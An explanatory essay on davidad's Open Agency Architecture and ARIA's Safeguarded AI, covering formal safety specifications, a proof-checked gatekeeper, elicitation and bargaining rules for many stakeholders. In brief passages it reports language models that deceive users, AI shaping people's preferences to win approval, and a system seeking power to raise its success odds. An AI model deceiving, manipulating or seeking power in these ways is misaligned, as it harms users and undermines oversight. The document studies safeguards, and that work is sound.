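# Bargaining among stakeholders in davidad's Open Agency Architecture

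## What the proposal is and what became of it

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building very powerful AI from separate parts that people can check, under the direction of many parties who want different things. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, published it in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In the plan, AI systems help each party state its wishes in a formal language. A bargaining procedure then picks one policy for all the parties. A policy is a rule that tells an AI system what to do in each situation. The OAA grew into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's aims have since changed somewhat from the original draft.

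davidad wanted an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without bringing on catastrophes of its own. The acute risk period is the span of years in which a badly made or badly used AI could do irreversible harm and nobody has a reliable defence. Ending it would take action on a very large scale, and whoever controlled an AI capable of such action could use it to impose their own aims on everyone else. Hence the many parties. davidad did not try to settle what humanity should want in the long run. He meant the OAA as a stopgap, and davidad told one reader that he would prefer AIs that people could trust as "virtuous moral agents", but feared that work of that kind would come too late.

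The name and many of the high-level ideas come from the researcher Eric Drexler, as *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) acknowledges. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* contrasts a single agent, which forms its own plans and carries them out, with an "open agency" that works more like an organisation. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise them, and still others carry out bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines, while people guide the whole. One very capable model could fill several of these roles. Formal proof and bargaining, both central to davidad's version, do not appear in Drexler's post.

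### The pipeline, from agenda to deployment

Suppose a group of states wants an AI system to guard against engineered pandemics. These states are the stakeholders, a term for the people, groups or states whose preferences count. An agenda-setting system first helps their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.

The next part is the world-model, a formal description of how the world behaves that people can use to test plans before anyone acts on them. AI services draft it from scientific data, and human experts review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system records who has approved each piece, where one stakeholder defers to another, and where they agree to disagree. The model would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad expected this to cost less than the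 Large Hadron Collider, but one commenter on their post found that estimate very implausible.

Scientists often have several rival models and no defensible way to assign odds to them. davidad therefore wanted the world-model to use credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. A guarantee that a policy π keeps the risk of harm within a limit ε requires P(harm under π) ≤ ε for every distribution P in the set. Suppose a policy lets an outbreak escape with probability 1% under one epidemiological model and 4% under a rival model. The credal set contains both models and every mixture of them, so the worst case is 4% and the policy fails a limit of 3%. An analyst who averaged the two models would get 2.5% and pass the policy. Much of the plan's difficulty lies in choosing a set wide enough to include something close to reality, yet narrow enough that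 some useful policy still passes.

The stakeholders then say what they want, and AI services called elicitors help turn their wishes into desiderata. A desideratum is a formal statement of one wish or limit about how events should unfold in the world-model, such as a cap on how much the system may increase anyone's risk of death. Some elicitors test the desiderata by looking for courses of events that satisfy all those written so far but that people would hate, which exposes what the drafters left out. The desiderata that a policy must meet together form a specification, which needs its own version control because a change to the world-model can alter what an old desideratum means.

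With both in place, a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and reward, trains inside the world-model. It produces policies that do well under many different weightings of the desiderata, so that a range of compromises is available at the later stages. A verified simulator tests each candidate policy against the worst developments that the credal sets allow, and a checking program proves bounds on how the policy will perform. AI heuristics may guide the search for a proof, but a bad one can only waste computing time, not make a false proof pass. Kolly and Segerie reported fast progress in verifying neural networks, from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, though for learned policies such checks still worked only in simple environments.

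The bargaining solver calculates the utility of each policy to each stakeholder and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. If the selection involves chance, the solver uses random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify. Stakeholders then read reports on the chosen policy and on how the world is likely to develop without it, and use some collective procedure, perhaps a weighted vote, to decide whether to deploy it.

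Deployment has a time limit. The top-level policy delegates detailed work to narrower, short-lived policies, and the training reward turns negative for any that run past their allotted time. The time limit for the top-level policy is less clear. In davidad's post, the founding coalition sets a limit of "some number of decades", while Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example. The difference matters to stakeholders because a poor bargain is much easier to tolerate for a week than for decades.

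davidad thought the hypotheses behind all this plausible, and expected that if one of them failed, the failure would show before deployment. The attempt would then be a flop and not a catastrophe.

### What the stakeholders bargain over

In the summary that davidad wrote for Kolly and Segerie, the OAA would "elicit independent goal specifications and even differing world-models from multiple stakeholders" and then apply a bargaining solution, a rule for picking one option, to the available policies. The solver's input is like a table with a row for each policy and a column for each stakeholder. Each entry is the policy's utility under that stakeholder's own specification and world-model. The output is one row, or a random draw among rows. This selects a policy without producing a shared specification, so stakeholders don't have to agree on a common statement of values, and two of them may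 accept the same policy for incompatible reasons.

In the pandemic case, two states may have exactly the same goal, as few deaths as possible, and still rank the policies in opposite orders, because one expects the next outbreak to come from a laboratory and the other from farm animals. If they agreed on the text "prevent pandemics", their whole dispute would remain. Separate world-models also change the mathematics of deciding for a group. A classic rule, due to the economist John Harsanyi, is to give each member's utility a fixed weight and maximise the sum. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves that this rule is wrong when the members hold different beliefs, and offers a more general one that takes account of what they may observe later.

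davidad still hoped to find a formal safety property, shared by all stakeholders, that conservatively implies limits on some of the worst outcomes and a guaranteed minimum for everyone, such as enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living. Neither his post nor Kolly and Segerie's explains how one such test fits with several world-models. A workable reading is that the credal set includes every stakeholder's model, so the safety proof holds whoever turns out to be right, while each stakeholder still scores the policies according to its own views.

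Neither post names a bargaining rule. The only description davidad gave, "a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution", fits many rules, including John Nash's, which is the best known. Davidad's replies to readers under the post don't name one either. The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's annex lists the mechanism as work still to be done and compares it to the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine the judgments of several grant recommenders.

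### Why rivals might join

davidad's main reason for a bargain is that it gives competitors a motive to stop racing. Decision-makers will sooner join a coalition to build safer AI, he argued, if they can see how its members will govern the result and why each of them will end up better off than under the status quo. The argument has a condition, which he stated himself: they must believe that even the winner of a race runs a nontrivial risk of existential catastrophe. In 2023 he thought that this belief was already widespread among the people who mattered, or soon could be.

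He also thought that the bargain would widen the plan's appeal. Governments that restrict AI in the name of safety ask the public to accept a technical judgment. If they require developers to serve many stakeholders, they can defend the rule as fair too. But that defence works only if someone specifies who gets substantial bargaining power, as davidad himself acknowledged. He mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities. Kolly and Segerie list this issue among their criticisms, under the heading of a political bargain in place of a technical solution. They credited the plan with addressing deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents.

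### From the OAA to Safeguarded AI

In March 2024 davidad added a note to the original post calling it "largely outdated". He had become a programme director at ARIA, and his programme thesis there had replaced the post. He would no longer use "OAA" as a proper name, though he still considered the new programme an open agency architecture.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) kept the OAA's technical core but narrowed its ambition. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within agreed limits, based on proofs that a small trusted program can check. The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one ordinary domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. It kept the human side of the OAA as a strand called sociotechnical integration, which covered collective deliberation about acceptable risks, "quantitative bargaining solutions",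 and go/no-go decisions on deployment.

The case for a coalition also survived, as a two-player game. Each player chooses between safe design and mainstream development, and the payoffs depend on how many years the safe path takes and what share of unconstrained AI's economic value it yields in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that people then expected 30 years and 3%, and with those figures neither player wants to cooperate. He hoped a successful programme would shift perceptions to 13 years and 6%, and with these each player does best by cooperating if the other does. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. This equilibrium concept is not a rule for dividing gains. The model also bears out davidad's earlier condition. If the players think an accident on the mainstream path is unlikely enough, the game becomes a prisoner's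 dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does.

Technical progress was slower than Kolly and Segerie had predicted in their roadmap. About two years later, one of them praised davidad's success in building coalitions but was most worried by the complete lack of prototypes. The same author also thought international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than expected.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview, davidad explained that several successive frontier models had exceeded his expectations. ARIA therefore dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, because the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. It turned instead to a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading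 candidate for first demonstrating the toolkit's value. The following April, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported that davidad had handed the programme over after almost three years to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start.

In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools and will finish at the end of 2027. Bargaining remains part of the programme, but it now concerns acceptable risks and safety specifications. Ammann wants processes by which diverse groups can deliberate over these, and bargaining solutions that combine the groups' preferences even when information about those preferences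 is incomplete. The term "shared specification" fits this much better than it fitted the OAA, where stakeholders were to bargain over the choice of a policy for a system that might change the course of the world.

### davidad's later views

By then davidad's own beliefs had changed more than the programme had. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour in January 2026, davidad argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 language models had grasped what it means to be good, where earlier ones had only mirrored human values. Alfour replied that no human or machine has discovered such a concept, and that the models regularly lied to him. davidad conceded that they "often try to deceive their users", but compared them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in the exam. His evidence is hard for others to assess because his renewed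 confidence came largely from talking to the models, which he admitted should make some people suspicious.

A few days later, in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad said that the default course of AI development, including AI that improves itself, now seemed to him likely to produce systems that could end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way. He put the remaining risk at 5–8% and called it unacceptable. He still favoured faster self-improvement over a pause, because openly available models were already close to dangerous abilities and the world would need well-disposed AI to build its defences, for instance by rewriting critical software in formally verified code.

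This removes much of the original motive for the OAA, which was a plan for people who could not count on an AI's values. He has also become less optimistic about the coalition. In 2023 he strongly favoured international governance, but he later saw little hope in it. He told Vals that governments had lost interest in AI safety and in cooperation generally, and that the spread of the technology no longer looked avoidable, given capable open models and a growing Chinese chip industry.

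## Stating preferences as formal constraints

### From a wish to a score

In the world-model, a possible future is a trajectory h = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), a sequence of world states and the actions the AI system takes. A desideratum is a function f that gives each trajectory a number. In davidad's version, the number is at most zero, where zero means the trajectory fully satisfies the desideratum and lower numbers mean worse violations.

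davidad's own illustration, which Kolly and Segerie pass on, is that you can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound pressure below 80 decibels. One function that does this is f(h) = min(0, 80 − L(h)), where L(h) is the loudest level that reaches the listener at any moment. A concert that peaks at 78 decibels scores 0. A concert with a single burst of 95 decibels scores −15, although both evenings end in the same silent hall.

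A score for end states alone would ignore what happens along the way. davidad argues in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) that such a score may always allow the ends to justify the means. For example, a policy might prevent every pandemic outbreak by confining people to their homes for ten years, after which the world could look very healthy. Stakeholders can forbid this by constraining trajectories, which include the years in between.

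Nobody can be certain which trajectory a policy will produce, so the proof bounds the probability of a breach across the whole credal set. Where stakeholders want the system to achieve something, davidad would cap the required probability at a level such as 98%, because a system with a reason to pursue every further fraction of a percent could always get it by gaining more power. He would also penalise departures from the course the world would have taken without powerful AI. The successor programme also uses a similar comparison. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing.

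### Why most desiderata are limits on harm

davidad did not expect anyone to write down all of human values. He relied instead on what he called the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). It holds that some set of these functions is simple enough for people to understand, that scores near zero on all of them make existential safety very likely, and that a policy could achieve such scores with technology within scientific reach. The set would demand far less than everything people care about and far more than not killing everyone. Stakeholders could add a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would buy time for the harder question of what an AI should value. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on a partial list for decades, given how much influence the system would have.

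To write the limits, davidad hoped to use boundaries. Andrew Critch, a researcher whose work he drew on, defines them in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch divides the world into a living system's interior V, an active boundary A through which it acts, a passive boundary P through which it perceives, and the environment E. The boundary is a Markov blanket if the interior and the environment affect each other only through it. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, which he calls infiltration, as the conditional mutual information

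I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the interior and the active boundary one moment later. It is zero if someone who already knows the system's interior and boundary would learn nothing more about what it does next by looking at its surroundings. A desideratum could put a ceiling on this quantity for every person.

A stabbing or an engineered virus breaches a person's boundary from outside, so a rule against breaches covers both. Cancer grows inside the boundary, and an AI system would have to cross it to intervene. davidad therefore accepted that the OAA could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer. The rule can also block help that people want. In a February 2024 dialogue, davidad gave the example of an overzealous protector of boundaries stopping tumour surgery that the patient had consented to. Critch's account allows for consent. For example,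 when two single-celled organisms each open up to exchange DNA, in line with their own decision rules, neither violates the other's boundary. davidad thought Critch's wider idea of "boundary protocols" would be better than his own if it worked, but he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

Boundaries may also help rivals agree on a text. Critch conjectures that parties will agree more easily on preferences they can express in widely shared concepts, such as information and causation, than on idiosyncratic ones, though he labels this as speculation.

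Manipulation is much harder to exclude, because persuasion enters through the senses, which the definition deliberately leaves open. A reader of davidad's list objected that specifying the absence of AI-driven mass manipulation requires first settling which arguments mislead people, and that this takes a full account of human values or of good philosophical reasoning. davidad replied that the world-model should make few assumptions about how people behave, so that a policy could keep human lives close to their normal course only by not interfering with them. The reader still could not see how to define "divergence" from the normal course, because any useful system will change people's futures in countless small ways. davidad's reply does not define it, and without a definition, a specification based on boundaries protects people's bodies much better than their minds.

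### What the elicitors do

Suppose a health minister in the pandemic coalition says that no laboratory leak should get out of hand. An elicitor has to express this in the world-model's variables, which requires the minister to make choices that the sentence left open. The result might be f(h) = min(0, 1,000 − N(h)), where N(h) is the number of people who catch a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory.

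The elicitor also searches for loopholes in the text it has helped to write. Here it might find a future in which N(h) stays at zero, but the system shuts all laboratories, vaccine research stops, and a virus from a farm kills millions. The minister is appalled and adds a limit on deaths from any outbreak, and the elicitor searches again.

davidad wanted human reactions to simulated futures to serve only this purpose, the discovery of forgotten safety properties. The policy never trains on people's approval, so it has no incentive to produce plans that merely look good to them. The search still depends on a model of what people would hate, though, and a search that comes back empty does not prove that the list is complete.

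Even a good list goes out of date when scientists revise the world-model. An early model might have a single variable for "infected", which modellers might later split to separate the disease from the weakened live virus in a vaccine. The old limit would then either ignore vaccination or forbid vaccinating more than 1,000 people, depending on which variable it refers to. davidad therefore wanted version control for preferences, with an operation like "rebase" in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, which reapplies earlier edits on top of a new base. Ammann's programme plans to store specifications as structured objects, so that when two edits clash the software can identify the constraint they violate and not just the lines of text that differ. Software cannot determine whether the minister would have agreed to the new meaning, so stakeholders have to review any revision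 that changes what they agreed to.

### Whether people can judge a formal specification

A commenter on davidad's original post objects to formally specifying preferences at all. The commenter argues that people have no formal specification of their wishes in their heads, so they can come to trust one only through informal judgment. But people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and a specification of what they want would be large. The commenter therefore asks why not use informal judgment directly.

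davidad answered that informal judgment is "buggy and inconsistent". People disagree with each other and with themselves, and they judge equivalent situations differently. He pointed to law, where societies have reduced harm by drawing ever more formal lines around what counts as definitely bad. He also had three reasons to think people could cope with the length. The best formal concepts might turn out to be very compact. Google's codebase runs to several billion lines, and according to davidad at least three people have reviewed every one of them. AI assistants could help too, although he warned that reading a language model's summary is no substitute for understanding the text, because such models often say false things.

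The comparison with law supports drawing formal lines, but laws work partly because judges interpret them in cases the drafters did not foresee, while a proof checker applies the text as written. The comparison with code review has a similar limit, because engineers also run the program and repair it when it misbehaves, whereas the OAA's stakeholders must get the specification right before deployment and can test it only in simulations. Time limits reduce this problem, since a coalition can revise the specification between deployments. Ammann acknowledges that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully.

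### Whether preferences are the right material

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences don't adequately represent human values. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go, so a system that knows only the rankings will extend them badly to new situations.

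People sometimes have no ranking between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. A utility function can't express that, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Experiments have found such gaps in real people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest richer ways to represent preferences, such as a range of values for each option. They also suggest changing the target of alignment to standards that suit an AI system's social role and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on.

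This criticism applies more to some parts of the OAA than to others. Part of it is that reward functions that add up a score for each moment, U = Σ R(s_t, a_t), cannot easily express a wish that someone keep a promise. davidad's functions avoid this problem by scoring whole trajectories. His limits on harm also look rather like negotiated standards. The criticism applies more to the bargaining solver, because it needs each stakeholder's utility for every policy. The paper also favours many AI systems, each with its own norms, whereas the OAA has a single top-level policy.

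*Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI, a system can win their approval by shaping what they want, and measuring how well their preferences are satisfied will not reveal this. An elicitor has some of this power when it chooses which futures to show the minister.

### The roadmap and the missing prototypes

In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad and Segerie, published a roadmap of nine projects towards a small working version. It simplified nearly everything. A council of experts could replace the world-model, and participants would score decisions directly instead of trajectories. In participatory budgeting, for instance, an option is a way of dividing a fixed sum among proposals. Each participant would tell the software what they care about, and it would suggest a way to measure it. For fairness,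 this could be the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Participants would then use sliders to weight the measures and see how the ranking of options changes.

davidad had already written bargaining code for two players, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had a very early interface for comparing relative values, and a few days of experiments on simplifying world-models had given promising results in low dimensions. Segerie later complained about the lack of prototypes, mainly of "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy that he and Kolly had proposed for testing the credal-set mathematics in a simple video game. He argued that someone should have built it within two years if it was easy, and that people deserved to know if it was hard. He thought that the AI Objectives Institute, which was behind the roadmap, had tried something, but he knew of nothing public. A reader who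 had studied the underlying theory for half a year replied that he could not guess what "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" meant. Another later pointed out that ARIA was now asking for a video-game demonstration in a funding call. In May 2026 Ammann still listed elicitation and auditing among the capabilities that the programme wanted developed.

### Whether any option clears everyone's minimum

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), which ARIA supported, studies a setting in which stakeholders provide much less information than a full set of utilities. An algorithm proposes a lottery over a fixed menu of options, and each stakeholder only accepts or rejects it. The algorithm must find a lottery that everyone accepts or establish that none exists.

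Stakeholder i has a hidden utility uᵢ(sⱼ) between 0 and 1 for each option sⱼ and a hidden minimum τᵢ. If the lottery gives option sⱼ the probability xⱼ, the stakeholder accepts when Σⱼ xⱼuᵢ(sⱼ) ≥ τᵢ. One of the paper's examples has three stakeholders and three options:

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
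| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option satisfies all three stakeholders, because stakeholder 2 rejects option 1, stakeholder 3 rejects option 2, and stakeholder 1 rejects option 3. The lottery in the last column satisfies all three. For stakeholder 3, the sum is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.32.

The algorithm has no access to this table, but it can find where a stakeholder's answers change. It queries stakeholder 3 about mixtures of options 1 and 3, halving the interval each time, until it finds that the answer changes from no to yes when option 3 has a probability of 12.5%. The same search on mixtures of options 2 and 3 finds the same threshold. These two points determine stakeholder 3's whole condition, which is that option 3 must have a probability of at least 12.5%.

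To ask fewer questions, the algorithm learns a stakeholder's condition only after that stakeholder refuses a proposal. In the example, it first proposes option 1 with certainty. Stakeholder 2 refuses, so the algorithm learns stakeholder 2's condition and proposes (0.375, 0.625, 0). Stakeholder 3 refuses this, so it adds stakeholder 3's condition and proposes roughly (0.297, 0.578, 0.125). Everyone accepts, so it never has to learn stakeholder 1's condition.

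With n stakeholders, m options, and utilities and minimums that are multiples of a small step ε, this method needs at most O(n² + nm log(1/ε)) questions, where O means "up to a constant factor". In the worst case that is no better than learning everyone's condition from the start, which takes O(nm log(1/ε)). A randomised version samples stakeholders and gives more weight to those who refuse. Its expected number of questions is O(nm log n + min{n, m³ log n} · m log(1/ε)). Choo and colleagues also prove that any method that is always right needs Ω((n − min{n, m}) + (min{n, m} − 1) log(1/ε)) questions, where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". For a fixed set of options, the number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. Even a single stakeholder may have to answer on the order of m questions.

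Randomisation helps most when many people judge a few options. With three options and 10,000 citizens, m³ log n is about 250, so the algorithm would have to learn the conditions of only a few hundred people, ignoring constant factors. If the stakeholders were twenty states, randomisation could not reduce the number whose conditions the algorithm has to learn. The OAA would also probably have far more than three policies to compare.

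If no lottery can satisfy everyone, the algorithm can identify a group of at most m stakeholders whose minimums conflict, without asking any more questions. In the simplest case, two stakeholders each insist on a 60% chance of their own favourite. The coalition then knows that it needs new options rather than more searching. It cannot easily settle for the lottery that the most members accept, because finding that lottery is NP-hard, and so in practice intractable for large cases, even when every utility is known.

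These results are theorems, and the paper does not test the method on real stakeholders. The method assumes honest and consistent answers, though Choo and colleagues note that real judgments may be noisy and depend on context. It also assumes that stakeholders care only about expected utility. That is reasonable for a service that sends 90% of its requests to a strong model and 10% to a safer one, because users experience the average. The OAA, however, would draw a top-level policy only once. Under the lottery in the table, stakeholder 3 has an 85% chance of an option worth 0.2, below its minimum of 0.3. Whatever the draw, at least one stakeholder gets an option it had rejected and must still honour the agreement.

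A lottery that every stakeholder accepts can still be unfair. The algorithm's lottery gives stakeholders 2 and 3 exactly their minimums, 0.7 and 0.3, while stakeholder 1 gets about 0.67, above a minimum of 0.6. This happens because the algorithm breaks ties by giving as much probability as possible to the first option on the list.

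## Choosing one policy by a bargaining solution

The order of options on a list is a poor reason for one stakeholder to do better than another. A bargaining solution instead chooses a policy by a rule that the stakeholders can examine and accept in advance. But applying the rule requires each stakeholder's utility for every policy, which is far more information than the yes-or-no answers that Choo and colleagues use.

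### From trained policies to a frontier

In the simplest version of davidad's plan, each training run searches for the policy that maximises w₁E[f₁(h)] + … + w_K E[f_K(h)], where f₁, …, f_K are the desiderata, w₁, …, w_K are their weights, and E is the expected value over trajectories h. The weights vary from run to run.

The solver then computes each policy π's expected score for stakeholder i, Uᵢ(π) = E[uᵢ(h)], where uᵢ comes from that stakeholder's specification and the expectation is taken under their world-model. A stakeholder with a credal set instead of a single distribution could report the lowest expected score across the distributions in the set.

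Suppose the pandemic coalition has only two members. North expects the next outbreak to come from a laboratory, and South expects it to come from a farm. Policy A spends nearly everything on laboratory security, policy C spends nearly everything on farms, and policy B divides the money. The policies' utilities, with North's first, are A = (12, 2), B = (7, 5) and C = (2, 6). If the two states fail to agree, each gets 0, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

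On a graph of these utilities, a lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between them. The Pareto frontier runs from A to B and from B to C. A lottery between A and C lies below the frontier. For example, even odds give North 7 and South 4, while B gives North 7 and South 5.

Training can easily miss B. If each state has one desideratum, with weight w for North's and 1 − w for South's, training produces A when w is above 0.375, C when w is below about 0.167, and B only in between. An engineer who tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 would not find B, and the solver would report lotteries between A and C as Pareto-optimal, because Pareto optimality in the OAA is relative to the policies that training has found.

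The solver next picks a point on the frontier. If the point lies between two policies, one of them has to be chosen at random. To do this, davidad suggested using drand, a service through which independent organisations jointly publish random numbers at regular intervals. The stakeholders would agree beforehand which future number to use, so nobody could redraw until they liked the result.

### Four rules for picking the point

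The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 to maximise the product of the stakeholders' gains over the disagreement point,

(U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂) … (Uₙ − dₙ),

among the options that leave nobody below it. He proved that, where lotteries are available and some option makes everyone better off than disagreement, no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the rule picks a Pareto-optimal option.
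- Symmetry: if exchanging the stakeholders' positions would leave the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: a change in the unit or the zero of one stakeholder's utility does not change which lottery the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the rule's pick is still available, the rule still picks it.

In a lottery between A and B, South's utility is 9.2 − 0.6x, where x is North's utility. The product of the two utilities, x(9.2 − 0.6x), is largest at x ≈ 7.67, where South gets 4.6. The solver therefore assigns a probability of about 13% to A and 87% to B.

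Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975. It gives each stakeholder the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable bargain. North could gain at most 12 and South at most 6, and the largest fraction both can get is about 70%. The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain, which usually means equal gains. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of utilities. It does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can pick a policy that leaves someone worse off than no agreement would.

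| Rule | Choice | Utilities (North, South) | Choice if South's units are ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | (12, 2) | C |
| Nash | A 13%, B 87% | (7.67, 4.60) | Same lottery |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A 27%, B 73% | (8.36, 4.18) | Same lottery |
| Egalitarian | B 67%, C 33% | (5.33, 5.33) | A |

Nash's rule satisfies the last of Nash's axioms, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not. Suppose policy C, to which neither rule gave any probability, is no longer available. Nash's choice stays the same. But South's best possible result falls from 6 to 5, which moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky point to about (9.05, 3.77) and leaves South worse off.

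Kalai and Smorodinsky replace it with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that if the available options improve for one stakeholder while the other's best possible result stays the same, the first does not end up worse off. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose engineers improve policy A so that South gets 4 from it instead of 2. Nash's rule now picks A outright, and South's utility drops from 4.6 to 4 even though its options improved. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, South's utility rises from 4.18 to about 4.57.

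Sensitivity to unused options looks like the more serious fault for the OAA, because someone has to choose the weightings for training, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule that person could shift the bargain by adding or leaving out an extreme policy. The Nash solution's fault matters too, since it could give South a reason to oppose better engineering. With three or more stakeholders, equal fractions may be available only at points that waste possible gains, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would need modifying to meet davidad's requirement of Pareto optimality.

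### Comparing one stakeholder's gains with another's

Utilities have no natural unit. If South multiplies all its numbers by ten, it still ranks every lottery as before, but the policies' utilities become (12, 20), (7, 50) and (2, 60). The sums are then 32, 57 and 62, so the utilitarian choice changes from A to C. The egalitarian choice moves to A, because North now always has the smaller number. Nash's product is ten times larger for every option, so the same lottery wins, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions don't change either.

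The utilitarian and egalitarian rules therefore need someone to decide how much a unit of South's utility counts against a unit of North's. Rivals in a coalition are unlikely to agree on that, which is a strong practical argument for Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. But the comparison sometimes matters morally. If South stands to lose lives and North convenience, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky treat the case exactly as if both stood to lose convenience, as long as each side's utilities keep the same proportions.

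A common compromise is to rescale everyone's utilities in the same way before adding them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this for stakeholders in organ allocation. It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights, scales every list to the same geometric length, and averages them. It also mentions the alternative of scaling the weights to sum to one. The choice of scaling can change which policy is picked. For North and South's utilities over the three policies, the utilitarian rule narrowly picks B after scaling to equal length and narrowly picks A after scaling to equal sums.

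### What Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems imply

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of at least three options into a complete and consistent group ranking. Arrow required that the group follow any unanimous preference, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that a similar theorem covers rules that pick a single winner, so the OAA doesn't avoid this problem merely because it needs one policy and not a full ranking.

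It escapes because the solver has more information. As *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) explains, Arrow's rules take rankings as input, while a later framework by Amartya Sen takes utility functions. Utilities alone are not enough, since Sen showed that the impossibility returns if nobody can compare them between people. Nash's rule also uses the disagreement point. To compare A with B, it asks how far each lies above the outcome of no agreement, which is a third option and therefore something that Arrow's condition forbids it to consult. (Arrow's condition is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns the ranking of a pair, while Nash's concerns options that leave the menu.)

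If the elicitors obtained only rankings, choosing one policy would be difficult. North ranks the policies A, B, C and South ranks them C, B, A. A method that awards two points for first place and one for second gives every policy two points.

Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to combine conflicting human feedback on AI behaviour, and that giving up one or another of Arrow's conditions leaves many methods to choose from. Their main concern was fine-tuning language models. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) studied a problem closer to the OAA's: how to find one policy for people with different reward functions. They describe each policy by how often it leads the system to each state and action. All the possible descriptions form a geometric solid, and a policy's standing with one person is the share of the solid's volume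 that this person likes less. A policy might, for example, beat 90% of the possibilities for North and 70% for South. These percentages do not depend on the units of anyone's reward function, and they make voting methods usable where there are infinitely many policies. However, revising the world-model could change the percentages even if it did not affect the leading policies, because each percentage depends on which other policies are possible.

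Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the main formal argument for the utilitarian rule. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if all individuals and the social planner have expected-utility preferences, then respect for unanimous preferences leads to a utilitarian evaluation. The planner must rank lotteries by a weighted sum a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ, plus a constant. The theorem does not fix the weights, and in the example equal weights lead to A or C depending on the units of South's utility. The theorem also assumes shared probabilities, which North and South lack.

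Nash's rule in effect sets its own weights. If each state's weight is one divided by its gain at the Nash point, 1/7.67 for North and 1/4.6 for South, the weighted sum is 2 for both A and B and about 1.57 for C. A utilitarian with these weights would accept any mixture of A and B, but Nash's rule selects only one. This violates expected-utility theory, under which a group never strictly prefers a lottery to every policy in it.

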